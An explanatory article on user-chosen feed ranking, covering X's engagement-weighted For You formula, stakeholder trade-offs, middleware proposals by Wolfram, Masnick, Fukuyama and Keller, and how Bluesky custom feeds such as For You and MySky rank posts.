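# User-chosen ranking algorithms: middleware, custom feeds and personal AI agents

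## Whose interests a feed ranking serves

A social media feed is the list of posts a person sees on opening an app such as X, Facebook or Bluesky. There are far more posts than anyone could read, so a ranking algorithm picks a few and puts them in order. On most large platforms, the company that runs the service also runs the ranking, and it uses the same algorithm for everyone, even though two people will see quite different posts.

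User-chosen ranking lets each reader decide which algorithm, from which supplier, orders their feed. One reader might choose a feed that academics built, another might choose a list of the newest posts, and a third might keep the platform's default. Much of the argument about this idea arises because a ranking affects more people than the one who reads it.

### From millions of posts to one feed

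Most recommendation systems work in three steps, as Jonathan Stray explains in *MySky*, a September 2026 AT Protocol article about a feed of the same name on the social network Bluesky. First, the system narrows the millions of posts on a platform to a few thousand that might be worth showing. Then it scores and sorts these by some definition of value. Finally, it adjusts the mix, for example to keep one author or topic from filling the whole feed.

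X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed, For You. In the accompanying notes, X (2026) describes two sources of candidate posts. Thunder holds recent posts from accounts the reader follows, and Phoenix searches all other accounts' posts for ones similar to what the reader has engaged with before. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen, and posts from accounts the reader has blocked or muted.

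Scoring comes next. A neural network takes the reader's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen separate actions. The reader might like the post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it or follow its author. The reader might also mark it as uninteresting, mute or block the author, or report it. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

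score = Σ weight × P(action)

Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The network scores each post independently of the other candidates, so ten posts by the same author could all score highly. This is one reason a feed needs the third step. X lowers the scores of repeat posts by one author, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the reader's network, keeps the top of the list, and finally checks for spam, gore and deleted posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the code that X released in 2025, counts four stages where Stray counts three, but it describes the same kind of score, a weighted sum of predicted engagements.

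### What engagement ranking optimizes

Engagement ranking orders posts by how much a reader is expected to interact with them. It predicts the chance that the reader will click, like, reply, share or keep watching, and weights each kind of interaction by an amount the platform sets.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), a study of Twitter, cites the company's internal experiments, in which people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed than with a reverse-chronological one. But users surveyed for the study also said which posts they wanted, and the engagement ranking did not serve those preferences, particularly on politics. It also selected more emotionally charged, partisan and hostile posts than the chronological feed did.

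A study reported three years later found something similar. Stanford HAI's news article *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on 19 personal values, from humility to hedonism, and compared each person's For You feed with their feed of followed accounts. For You was more likely to boost posts at odds with a user's values than posts in line with them. Epstein's explanation is that platforms use engagement as a stand-in for interest because it is easy to measure, and people often engage with things that annoy them. Replies seem to matter most. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, they made up under seven percent of interactions but counted for much more than likes.

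Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the finding was out of date. He said X knew that people who replied angrily to posts were shown more posts like them, and that in July 2026 it gave predicted replies a fifteenfold boost when the post came from a friend, after which ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. Engadget's writer, judging from one feed, had not noticed a decline. Whoever is right about the result, the episode is a fair example of how these systems change: people at the company disliked what the feed was doing and adjusted how much one signal counted.

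The 2023 study found that ranking by what readers say they want might show them more content that reinforces what they already believe. A reader could be happy with that, but other people might not be, and they have an interest in how the feed is ranked too. A platform therefore shouldn't necessarily rank by readers' stated preferences alone.

### Who else has a stake

Recommender systems are software that picks posts, songs or jobs for people. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) defines their stakeholders very broadly, as anyone who can affect the delivery of recommendations or is affected by it. *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017) sorts stakeholders into the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers who supply the items, and the platform.

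Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, include parties less directly involved in a recommendation. For example, a songwriter earns royalties when people play someone else's recording of the song, and children receive the books their teacher chose from a recommended list. A job site must also meet the requirements of a government agency that polices hiring discrimination, even though the agency may never use the site. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) also counts the people an item is about, such as a community in the news.

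Readers, people who post to reach an audience, advertisers, the company, and the people discussed in posts all have a stake in a social platform's feed, and the general public probably does too. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarizes research on nearly 5,000 X users, which suggests that turning on the For You feed may shift people's political opinions in a conservative direction and that the shift persists after they return to a chronological feed. If feeds can do that, anyone who lives under the same government as X's users has some interest in how X ranks posts, even if they have never used the app.

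A stakeholder in a system is not necessarily a principal, a person on whose behalf the system is supposed to act. A list headed "Recommended for you" implies that the reader is the only principal. Burke and colleagues observe that such wording is common and that platforms are often reluctant to discuss the other parties, even though they routinely take them into account. The researchers did find one admission at the bottom of a Spotify help page, where the company says that it puts listeners' satisfaction first, but that the cost of a piece of content, or whether Spotify can make money from it, may influence what it recommends.

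Even a platform that cares only about its own profit has to give other parties something, and decide how much, because its success depends on people who can leave. In the 2017 paper's example of a job site, job seekers who get useless suggestions ignore them or go to a competitor, and employers whose openings reach no acceptable candidates advertise somewhere else. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) grants that the company is the only party that counts, but only in the trivial sense that a single organization builds the system for its own purposes.

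Burke and colleagues illustrate such a decision with a simulated shop. The recommender looks for profitable items among those whose predicted rating from the user meets a threshold. With the threshold at 4.9, users get only what they like best, but so few items qualify that there is little extra profit to gain. At 3.0, many profitable items qualify, but users reject many of them. Profit was highest at 4.5, which is a compromise of sorts, but it took users' interests into account only through the sales the shop would lose by ignoring them.

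### Weighing one interest against another

Aggregation means combining the interests of several people into one decision, and a platform that serves more than one party has to do it somehow. The simplest method is a weighted sum. Estimate how much each stakeholder would benefit if the reader saw the post, multiply each benefit by a weight for that stakeholder, and add:

score = Σ weight of stakeholder × benefit to stakeholder

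This has the same form as X's formula, with people in place of actions.

In this invented example, post A is a celebrity's joke. It is fun to read but of little use to the public or to the celebrity, who already has a huge audience. Post B is a local reporter's thread about the town's water supply. The reader would enjoy it less, but it would help the reporter and the town more. The weights in the last two columns are for the reader, the author's side and the public, in that order.

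| | Reader | Author's side | Public | Score at 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | Score at 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.705 | 0.51 |
| Post B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.575 | 0.65 |

Post A's score at the first set of weights is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.705, which puts the joke on top. At the second set the water supply wins. If the author's side and the public always split the remaining weight equally, the order flips where the reader's weight is 5/9, or about 0.56. No fact about the two posts settles which side of that line is the right one. Somebody has to set the weights. (The benefits are no easier. To write 0.9 for the reader and 0.7 for the public, someone has had to put a laugh and a better-informed town on the same scale.)

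Burke and colleagues, who are concerned with judging whole recommender systems rather than single posts, list several other rules. A designer can turn an interest into a hard limit, for example by removing every post that benefits the public by less than 0.5 and ranking the rest by what the reader likes. In the invented case, that removes post A. Experts can also compare options in pairs, and a model can learn from their verdicts. Another approach is to find the Pareto frontier, the set of options where no party can do better without another doing worse. Posts A and B are both on it, since the reader does better with A and everyone else does better with B, so it doesn't help to choose between them. With any of these rules, someone still has to pick the limit, choose the experts or break the tie.

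X's published formula has terms only for what the reader might do, and none for the author or the public. Other interests affect the feed indirectly. A weight on following the author rewards posts that build an audience, a separate module places advertisements and keeps them away from sensitive content, and the last filter removes gore whether or not the reader would have engaged with it. Together these choices determine how much each party gets, without anyone having to write the trade-off down as a single set of weights.

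X makes the choices and revises them often. The *Code-Level Audit* notes that the 2025 code contains only default values; X sets the real ones while the system runs, and they can differ between experimental groups of users. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X published parameters too in August 2026, but withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written after Twitter first released code in 2023, mentions that the company had already updated the file of weights once since then.

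*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user called Mick, tracks the weights in the months after August 2026. Mick reads each release with the help of an AI model, so the figures deserve some caution. According to the thread, the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −52.272 in mid-October and −55.72 some weeks later, while the weight on a like stayed at 0.708. With the latest weights, a post with a 50 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a "not interested" would score 0.354 − 0.557 = −0.203 on these two terms, compared with 0.354 − 0.432 = −0.078 with the August weights. An author's posts could therefore have fallen in the feed over this period even if the author had changed nothing.

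### Leaving the choice to the reader

A company could let each reader choose a ranking algorithm instead of looking for one set of weights that suits everyone. One reader could see jokes first and a neighbour could see news about the water supply first, without the two having to agree. Middleware proposals, which would open ranking to outside suppliers, rest on this idea, and Bluesky has put a version of it into practice. In *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*, Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues (2024) accept algorithms as such but object to the central control and secrecy of mainstream feeds, and to their putting engagement above all else. They want an open marketplace of algorithms in which people have more say over where their attention goes.

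If that works, a common set of weights seems unnecessary, and much of the dispute over what platforms owe to whom goes away.

The invented posts give some reason for doubt. A reader who picks a ranker that considers only the reader's own benefit has in effect chosen the weights 1, 0 and 0. Post A then wins by 0.9 to 0.5, and the interests of the reporter and the town, who had no part in the choice, get no weight. A reader could also pick a more public-spirited ranker such as MySky, which scores each post for likely engagement and for how constructive it is, including things like reasoned argument and a real attempt to communicate across differences. The second score represents something close to a public interest. The reader can change the weights on the two scores, which are equal by default, but the people who built the feed chose that default and decided what counts as constructive.

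Letting each reader choose a ranking algorithm may avoid aggregation, or it may only change where aggregation happens and who does it. Anyone who suspects the latter should be able to say where it happens. It might be inside the feeds on offer, in the default ranking, in rules that apply whatever people choose, or in the effects on people who never made the choice. The same question arises for AI agents that each act for one person, because those people's interests can also conflict.

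## The proposal to let third parties rank the feed

Middleware is third-party software that sits between a user and a platform and ranks, labels or filters posts as the user chooses. The word became common in this sense in 2020, but two people had worked out much of the idea in 2019. Stephen Wolfram, the founder of a software company, wanted existing platforms to open one step of their process to third parties. Mike Masnick, who edits the website Techdirt, wanted platforms to give up their exclusive hold on users' posts.

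### How the idea developed

In 2019, critics of the big platforms were asking for more transparent algorithms or limits on them. Wolfram (2019), in *Optimizing for Engagement*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that June, argued that neither would achieve much. A machine-learned ranker consists mostly of numbers that no person chose, so reading them reveals little about why one post beat another. Hiding a user's ethnicity or politics from the ranker doesn't help either, because it can usually infer them from its other data. If nobody can usefully inspect a ranker, people should at least be able to choose whose ranker they trust. Wolfram also required that his plan not harm the platforms' engineering or income, as he explains in *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet* (2019).

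Masnick made his case that August in *Protocols, Not Platforms*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A protocol is a shared technical standard that anyone can build on. Email runs on several, so someone who leaves Gmail for another provider can still write to everyone they know. Masnick wanted social media to work the same way, with many companies offering their own interfaces and filters for the same posts. A reader might start with a filter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and adjust it to show more news about the European Union. Platforms had recently and controversially banned the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones. Under Masnick's plan, nobody would have to make that decision for everyone. Most people's filters would probably exclude Jones, but his fans could still choose to see him. That December, Jack Dorsey, then chief executive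 of Twitter, cited the essay when he announced Bluesky, as Masnick recounts in *The case for a technical free speech fix* (2019).

A Stanford working group on the power of digital platforms, led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, began in January 2020. Its *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*, published that November by the Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet, proposed "an editorial layer" between the dominant platforms and their users. The proposal was closer to Wolfram's plan than to Masnick's, since the big companies would stay and other firms would take over part of the editorial work.

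Four years later, Fukuyama revisited the proposal with Hogg, DiResta and others in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg et al., 2024). They still think middleware depends for now on major platforms giving it access, but they see newer networks such as Bluesky and Mastodon as another place for it to start.

### Who would do what

Wolfram's testimony has the clearest division of labour. The platform keeps the accounts and posts and sells the advertising. It also turns each post and each user into a list of numbers, called features, that capture things such as how similar two videos are. When a reader opens the app, the platform sends the features to the "final ranking provider" the reader has chosen. The provider's program ranks the posts, and the platform shows them in that order with advertisements. Wolfram would probably run the provider's program on the platform's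 machines, so that personal data doesn't spread to many other companies.

The platform would still control part of the ranking, because it extracts the features. Wolfram notes that the features machines use are usually those that make their task easiest. If that task was predicting clicks, the features may contain very little about whether a post is accurate or fair to its opponents, and a provider would struggle to rank by those qualities. Masnick's protocol avoids this problem by giving everyone the posts themselves, but each provider then has to process them or pay someone who does.

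Under Wolfram's plan, the platform would pay the provider a commission out of its advertising income. He thought total revenue could even rise, since better ranking would serve both users and advertisers. Hogg and colleagues are less sure that platforms would agree, because giving users more control might reduce engagement and revenue per user, at least in the short run. For funding providers, they consider shared advertising revenue, subscriptions, small payments per use and grants. Block Party, their example of a subscription business, sold protection against harassment on Twitter and had paying customers, but had to shut the tool down after losing access to the platform's API, the interface through which outside software reads and changes a platform's data.

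Some responsibility for content would also move to the providers. Wolfram expected platforms to ban only what was plainly illegal and leave everything else to the providers, some of whom would carry a controversial author and some of whom wouldn't. Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, also protects makers of filtering tools, but Hogg and colleagues report that its scope is unsettled, including whether it protects a toolmaker whom a platform sues. Platforms also worry about paying for someone else's misconduct. Facebook faced a $5 billion fine after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica took personal data from millions of profiles. Hogg and colleagues therefore suggest some legal protection for platforms that allow middleware.

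### From a label to a new ranker

Middleware can mean anything from a small badge next to a headline to a complete replacement for the platform's algorithm. The main variants differ in what the outside service can work on.

| Variant | What the service works on | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Sources or posts the reader is about to see | Adds a rating or a warning |
| Filters | The posts the platform has picked for this reader | Hides some of them |
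| Reordering in transit | Each batch of posts on its way to the app | Order, with additions and removals |
| Constraints | The goals of the platform's own ranker | Properties of the whole feed, such as political balance |
| Final ranking | The platform's features for posts and users | The order, and which posts make the feed |
| Full replacement | Every recent post on the platform | Everything except what the platform has deleted |

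NewsGuard is an example of light labelling. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes it as a browser plugin that scores the credibility of over 6,000 sources of news and information. Fukuyama said he wanted to see more products like it, though installing it doesn't change which posts a platform shows or their order.

The row on constraints covers Wolfram's other suggestion, a "constraint provider" that sets requirements for the platform's ranking instead of ranking items itself. It might require that a reader get, on average, as many left-leaning as right-leaning items, and the platform would then train a version of its own ranker with that requirement among its goals. He expected this to be harder to build than final ranking, because each constraint in effect needs its own ranker. Some constraints would also fail because they call for kinds of posts that nobody has written.

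Hogg and colleagues think reordering in transit is perhaps the easiest to implement, and academics already do it for experiments without asking the platform. This method can't retrieve a good post that the platform never considered, unless it adds the post from elsewhere. How much power moves away from the platform therefore depends heavily on which row of the table a proposal falls in, and advocates don't always specify.

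### Power, whatever the quality of the feed

Fukuyama's argument is about who controls feeds, while most complaints are about their content, such as too much rage or too many lies. A few private companies, run by people nobody elected, decide which political news and opinion an enormous number of people see. He and his Stanford colleagues compared this control to a loaded gun and asked whether it was safe to leave it on the table.

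Liberal democracies don't give people concentrated political power on the assumption that they mean well, Fukuyama and his co-authors argue in a *Foreign Affairs* essay summarized in Democracy Digest's *How to save democracy from technology*. A platform's current owner may have no wish to misuse that power, and its ranking may be excellent, but the argument would still apply because the company could change the ranking the week before an election. Middleware might therefore be worth having even if the average middleware feed were somewhat worse than the platform's own.

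This explains why Fukuyama and some of his critics seem to talk past each other. In a 2021 exchange in the *Journal of Democracy*, several scholars argued that middleware would not stop the flow of toxic content and might increase it. Fukuyama (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, describes the aim as reducing the platforms' power over political speech. The critics could be right about toxic posts and the proposal could still achieve that aim. (Someone who gets more abuse as a result might reasonably say that it was the wrong aim.)

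Daphne Keller, who directs a Stanford program on platform regulation and used to be a lawyer at Google, supports the proposal partly because the alternatives look worse. Breaking up a social network may not last, since people want to be where everyone else is. Middleware keeps the network whole but makes its owner share what newcomers can't easily copy, much as telephone companies have had to license parts of their networks to rivals. In Keller (2021), *The Future of Platform Power*, she adds that the First Amendment stops US lawmakers from ordering platforms to remove many kinds of dangerous speech or to carry particular messages, but that middleware does not violate it. By 2024 she and her co-authors were more careful, writing that a law forcing platforms to work with middleware might still count as compelling them to speak, depending on its wording.

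The weak point in the argument from power is that it needs many suppliers with substantial numbers of users. According to ProMarket, Madhavi Singh argues that middleware could itself become concentrated unless regulators impose safeguards, such as mandatory access to platforms' APIs and structural separation. Hogg and colleagues share the worry. Most people may never look for a ranker, in which case the companies with the cheapest marketing and the most addictive product could win. If one of them ended up ranking most people's feeds, it would hold the power that middleware was meant to take from the platforms.

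### Processing, payment and moderation

Keller saw four problems to solve before middleware could work: processing the data, paying the providers, moderating the content, and protecting the privacy of users' friends. She worried least about processing, because Twitter was working on it and Wolfram had told Congress that it was possible.

According to the 2024 report, people post perhaps 500 million items on X each day, or about 5,800 a second. A service that wants to replace the ranker completely has to take in all of these posts, organize them by topic and by how people respond to them, and then choose among them in a fraction of a second when a reader opens the app. Hogg and colleagues think this is well beyond what a small startup can do alone, but services can share the work. On Bluesky, a few large services can collect and index the posts, and many small feed builders can use the results.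 This makes middleware cheaper to start, but it also makes everyone dependent on those few large services.

On payment Keller had no solution, only the warning that without a profit motive middleware won't happen at a large enough scale.

Facebook employs tens of thousands of people to moderate posts in dozens of languages, which a small middleware company can't afford to do. Keller proposes a shared database as a partial solution. If a risqué Brazilian pop song goes viral, someone translates the lyrics once, and each provider uses the translation to make its own decision about the song. The database could also explain Kurdish militant slang or the political meaning of shirt colours in Thailand.

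Information and judgment are hard to separate. A note that a certain shirt signals far-right sympathies also suggests a judgment about the person in the photo. The big platforms are most likely to write such notes because they have the staff, so many independent services might repeat Facebook's opinions. Keller thinks this could bring back the uniformity that middleware was supposed to end.

The Internet Content Rating Association tried a similar idea, which failed in the early 2000s. It planned to let people choose among trusted curators who would rate websites. A parent might use a block-list from her church, or block most sexual content but add an allow-list from Planned Parenthood so that health information got through. The curators never turned up. Rating websites was tedious, and nobody could earn money from it. Keller admits that much was different then, and the failure of a project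 without pay doesn't show that paid curators would fail too. But volunteer labelers on Bluesky have since struggled with the volume of requests, which fits her concern.

### The friends who never agreed

Privacy is the hardest of Keller's problems, because it involves someone other than the person who chooses the service.

A reader can consent to a middleware company seeing their own data, but a feed consists mostly of what other people post. Keller imagines a cousin who shares breastfeeding pictures with a short list of friends, and who also comments on Keller's private post, claiming that covid vaccines are a hoax. If Keller installs middleware, should the company see the pictures or the comment? She can't consent on her cousin's behalf, and her cousin may never have heard of the company.

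Fukuyama answers that the service shouldn't see friends' private posts at all. This protects the cousin, but a fact-checking service then can't respond to her claim about vaccines, and it misses most of what it is supposed to rank. In the Facebook data that Keller cites, the average user had 328 friends, of whom about 54 posted publicly. Middleware couldn't see posts from the other 274. The gap was much smaller on Twitter, where about 13 percent of posts were private. Facebook's own ranker has access to all posts, so middleware would find it hard to compete.

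Keller sees problems with the other options too. The service could ask each friend for permission, but if middleware became popular, people would get a stream of requests from companies they don't know. The law could let friends sue over misuse, but by then the data would already have spread, and the company may be in another country. Facebook could vet the services, but that would put it in charge of its own competitors. Allowing users to hand over their friends' data freely is more or less what led to the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

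Platforms can also use this concern for their own purposes. Facebook sued Power Ventures, which combined feeds from several networks, under anti-hacking law, and the suit put the company out of business. In 2020 Facebook threatened to block election researchers at New York University, whose browser extension collected political advertisements from volunteers' accounts, because the extension could also see friends' posts. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much these actions protected users' friends rather than Facebook itself.

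The most promising solution to the privacy problem, suggested by Wolfram and developed by Hogg and colleagues, is to run the provider's program on the platform's machines, in a sealed environment where the provider never sees a post. A cousin's pictures would stay on the platform where she posted them, and the service could still rank them. She would have no say over whose program ranks them, but she has no say over Facebook's ranking either. The remaining difficulty is that the platform would have to become something like a cloud-computing company for its rivals, which Hogg and colleagues doubt any platform would do without payment or a legal requirement.

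### Would people choose themselves apart?

The most common objection to middleware is that people would use it to avoid those they disagree with. Someone could pick a feed that shows only views they share, and a conspiracy movement could run its own (Hogg and colleagues mention a possible "QAnon feed"). Fact-checks would also reach fewer people, because middleware labels, unlike those a platform applies for everyone, appear only to users who signed up for them. Since trust in fact-checkers often divides along party lines, the people who most need a correction would be the least likely to see it.

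Masnick anticipated this objection in 2019. He replied that trolls and extremists are already on the big platforms, and nothing has got rid of them. If users could choose their filters, the popular ones would leave these people out, so they would mostly talk among themselves and find it much harder to recruit. As evidence, he pointed out that the alternative networks people joined after Facebook and Twitter expelled them hadn't grown much.

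That evidence is weaker than it looks. Joining one of those networks meant opening a new account on a site where you knew hardly anyone, which may be a large part of why they stayed small. With middleware, a reader could switch to an extreme feed in a moment and keep every friend and follower. Masnick may still be right that most people would never see such a feed, but the comparison doesn't show that few would choose it.

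Wolfram replied that a platform could work out which ranking providers give similar results and which differ widely, then mix them so that a reader got their usual feed 80 percent of the time and other points of view the remaining 20 percent. This is easy to build, but he offers it to people who want to see other views, so it doesn't address the objection about people who don't.

Hogg and colleagues concede more than either of them. They accept that middleware could deepen divisions, and they no longer leave everything to the reader's choice. They mainly propose measuring each service on bridging, which is how far it favours posts that help people relate across a disagreement, and attaching consequences to the score. A service that scored well might become the default or get a larger share of revenue. A poor score might lead to a warning, and if it stayed poor for long enough, the service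 could lose its certification, so that some platforms would exclude it.

A minimum bridging score would considerably change the original proposal. In the working group's version, a variety of intermediaries would take over decisions that a single chief executive used to make. A minimum score would again subject them all to one shared decision. It resembles the hard limit that a designer can place on a single company's ranker, except that it removes whole rankers rather than individual posts. People who want a harsher feed would lose something so that everyone else could have a less divided society, and somebody has to judge how much of one to give up for the other.

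Hogg and colleagues don't claim to have settled who should decide. Technical standards bodies could write the specifications but seem less suited to setting social goals. Industry groups might make some of the decisions. For the most contentious questions, such as the minimum standard for certification, Hogg and colleagues think there may be "no good decider" and suggest trying public deliberation.

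## How a custom feed works on Bluesky

Bluesky launched custom feeds in May 2023. Anyone can build the algorithm behind one, and any user can choose it. Of the variants of middleware, this comes closest to full replacement, because the builder can choose from all the public posts on the network, not just a selection the platform has already made. It also avoids most of the privacy problem in Keller's example of her cousin. Posts, follows and likes on Bluesky are all public, as Kleppmann and colleagues explain, so a feed builder can use them without seeing anything that someone shared only with friends.

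### From a tap to a page of posts

A reader can pin a feed she likes to a bar in the app, next to Bluesky's own feeds, and swipe between them. Bluesky runs on a standard called AT Protocol, whose developer guide *Custom Feeds* describes what happens when she opens the feed.

The feed's maker publishes a small record that names the feed and identifies its feed generator, the server that runs it. A central Bluesky service called the App View looks up this record and sends the server a request with the reader's identifier. A signature made with the key to the reader's account proves the request is genuine. The request also specifies how many posts to return, usually 10 or 30, as Greenwood and Garg (2026) report in *Paper Skygest*, their study of a feed they built for posts about research.

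The generator sends back little more than an ordered list of post addresses. The App View finds the text, pictures and names, adds details such as the number of likes, and sends the finished page to the reader's app. If the reader scrolls to the end, Bluesky requests the next page from the generator and includes the point where the last one stopped.

Speed matters because the reader is waiting while the server chooses posts. Choosing them on request takes more than six seconds for three quarters of Paper Skygest's users, because the server has to look up whom they follow. Greenwood and Garg therefore prepare each user's list in advance, every 20 minutes, so the server can answer in about 50 milliseconds. A first-time visitor gets a single post asking them to refresh in a few seconds.

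Bluesky places no constraints on the list of posts a generator returns. A generator could always return the same five posts to everyone, and the guide mentions a fixed list as the simplest possible feed. The list can include posts by people the reader has never followed. A feed's maker can also use the list to send readers a message. For example, Paper Skygest puts a thread about its research and how to opt out at the top of the feed on a reader's first five visits.

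After the generator returns a list of post addresses, Bluesky arranges the posts into threads, removes deleted ones and applies its moderation, so the reader may not see exactly what the generator sent. Kleppmann and colleagues include muted accounts and content-filter settings among the few things Bluesky keeps private, so a generator presumably can't take them into account. If a third of the posts it returns come from an account the reader has muted, she would see only the rest.

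Most generators get their posts from the firehose, a public stream of activity across the network. Bluesky also filters this stream before generators receive it, removing illegal content and high-volume spam.

A maker can change the algorithm at any time, and the reader's pinned feed keeps its name and its place in the bar. Two people who picked the same feed may not get the same algorithm, since makers run experiments. Greenwood and Garg, for example, have given a random subset of their users a version that includes reposts. In practice, a reader chooses a maker and trusts that maker with the details, and makers decide much more in some feeds than in others.

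### A keyword feed

The simplest useful feeds select posts that contain a particular word or symbol. Bluesky's *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023) gives the example of What's Science, a feed that picks up any post containing the test tube emoji. Its generator can monitor the firehose, store the matching posts, and return them with the newest first. The developer guide suggests that most feeds can delete anything older than 48 hours. If keywords are too crude, the feed's maker can use a language model to check whether each post is on topic.

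Choosing this rule means weighing one person's interests against another's, even though the maker only picks the emoji, authors decide whether to use it, and posts are sorted by time. Suppose ten authors use the emoji on a given day. Nine of them post once and the tenth posts twenty times. The tenth author then has 20 of the 29 posts, or 69 percent of the feed. The rule gives this author more attention than the other nine combined, although no one decided that the author deserved it. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) makes the same complaint about chronological feeds in general, where whoever posts most often is the loudest. The maker of Quiet Posters, a popular Bluesky feed, made the opposite choice and favours people who don't post much.

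The maker of a community feed also decides who may take part. *Greensky*, a feed about climate, shows posts in chronological order if they match its keywords and come from accounts on an opt-in list. Its maker publishes the list and the keywords in a spreadsheet, so anyone can check why a post did or didn't appear. The maker built it for people who used to discuss climate on Twitter, and hopes it carries the work of the best academics, activists and communicators in the field. A reader who also wants the views of oil company engineers will find them there only if those engineers joined the list and used the keywords. She can look elsewhere, but Greensky applies its maker's rules to every reader.

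Readers can write their own keyword rules with tools such as SkyFeed and Graze. Wiggins, a Bluesky user who set out to build his own feed, knew from past attempts that this takes too much work, because he had to keep updating the filters as his interests changed. He wanted a feed that would learn from his behavior.

### For You and other people's likes

Bluesky's For You feed, made by someone who goes by spacecowboy, learns from what people do. It is unrelated to X's main feed of the same name. According to the For You playground, a public page for trying out the algorithm, the feed looks up which posts you have liked, finds users whose likes overlap with yours, and recommends the other posts those users liked.

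If you liked a photograph of a heron that forty people had liked before you, For You finds the other posts those forty have liked. If twelve of them liked a thread about wetlands, the thread gets some credit from each of the twelve. The feed repeats this for your other likes, by default the 500 most recent, and ranks the posts by their total credit.

By default, the feed considers only people who liked a post before you did. Its designers may assume that someone who found one good post early is likely to find the next one early too.

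Very popular posts are a problem for this method. Almost any group of forty people will include a few who liked the day's biggest joke, so their likes reveal little about your taste in particular. For You can correct for this with a popularity penalty:

final score = score / popularity^penalty

At a penalty of 0, popularity makes no difference. The suggested values in the playground range from 0.1 to 0.5. In this invented example, popularity is the total number of likes. The joke scores 20 and has 10,000 likes, and the wetlands thread scores 8 and has 100 likes.

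| Penalty | Joke | Wetlands thread | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 | Joke |
| 0.1 | 7.96 | 5.05 | Joke |
| 0.3 | 1.26 | 2.01 | Thread |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Thread |

At a penalty of 0.5, the joke's score is 20 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.20. The joke has 100 times as many likes and 2.5 times the score before the penalty, so the order flips where 100^penalty = 2.5, at a penalty of about 0.2, which is well inside the suggested range. A slightly higher or lower setting therefore determines whether a little-known author gets read. The author doesn't control that setting, and in the ordinary feed the reader doesn't either.

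For You ranks posts using the likes of people who share some of your taste, and its settings determine how it combines those likes into one list. One setting reduces the credit from repeated matches with the same person, so someone who liked thirty of the same posts as you has less than thirty times the influence of someone who liked one. Another reduces the credit from a shared like if many other people later liked that post too. Other settings control how quickly old posts sink and spread out posts by the same author.

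For You uses likes from the whole network, so people who have never opened the feed can still affect what it recommends. Most of the people whose likes it uses don't know this. Some likes are only meant to thank a friend for a reply, and the feed can't distinguish these from likes that show enthusiasm for a post. Spacecowboy has built a dashboard where users can see how their own likes helped bring posts to other people.

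Wiggins complains that For You gives too much weight to the people he follows and too little to the topics he cares about. The three steps don't use follows. But people can only like posts they see, and many of those posts come from accounts they follow, so follows may still affect the feed through likes. If so, the feed depends partly on what other feeds showed the reader earlier.

### MySky and the meaning of "constructive"

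MySky comes from a research project at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University. The feed was called GreenEarth, a pun on Bluesky, until August 2026, but Stray (2026) says in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that most people thought it was about climate change. MySky uses likes, as For You does, but it also scores the character of the post itself, and readers can adjust most of the process with sliders.

The first group of sliders controls where posts come from. In the panel that DiResta and Kramer show, people the reader follows get 30 percent of the weight, posts those people liked get 20 percent, authors and topics she has liked before get 25 percent, and posts that are popular across the network get 25 percent. The total is fixed, so raising one source lowers the others. She can also set how far back the feed looks, from a few hours to a week.

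MySky then scores each post for likely engagement and for constructiveness. The constructiveness score uses classifiers developed through Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates qualities of online comments. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026), reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise the score, while generalization, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it.

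In a hypothetical example, a sarcastic post about the mayor scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and a resident's account of why she changed her mind about a new road scores 0.5 and 0.7. If MySky adds up the weighted scores, the default weights of 0.5 each give the sarcastic post 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 and the resident's post 0.60. If a reader changes the weights to 0.7 for engagement and 0.3 for constructiveness, the totals become 0.62 and 0.56, and the sarcastic post ranks first. A separate slider adjusts the amount of politics. MySky applies penalties for repeated authors and topics last.

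Each post has a panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" According to the AT Protocol article on MySky, the panel shows which source the post came from and how much each score and penalty contributed to its position, which is far more than X's users get. If a post annoys a reader, she can see, for example, that it was included as a popular post and moved up because of its predicted engagement, so she knows which two sliders to move.

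The sliders don't let her change the makers' definition of "constructive". Moral outrage is probably the hardest case for that definition. Tech and Social Cohesion stress that anger and strong disagreement can be constructive, and that the aim is to separate conflict that helps people relate to each other from conflict that only provokes more reactions. That's a reasonable aim, but a classifier has to make the distinction one post at a time. Someone who writes furiously, and with good reason, about a factory that poisoned a river might lose points for outrage and gain too few for reasoning. Readers who think the classifier got this wrong can turn the slider down, but the author can't do anything about readers who leave it where it is.

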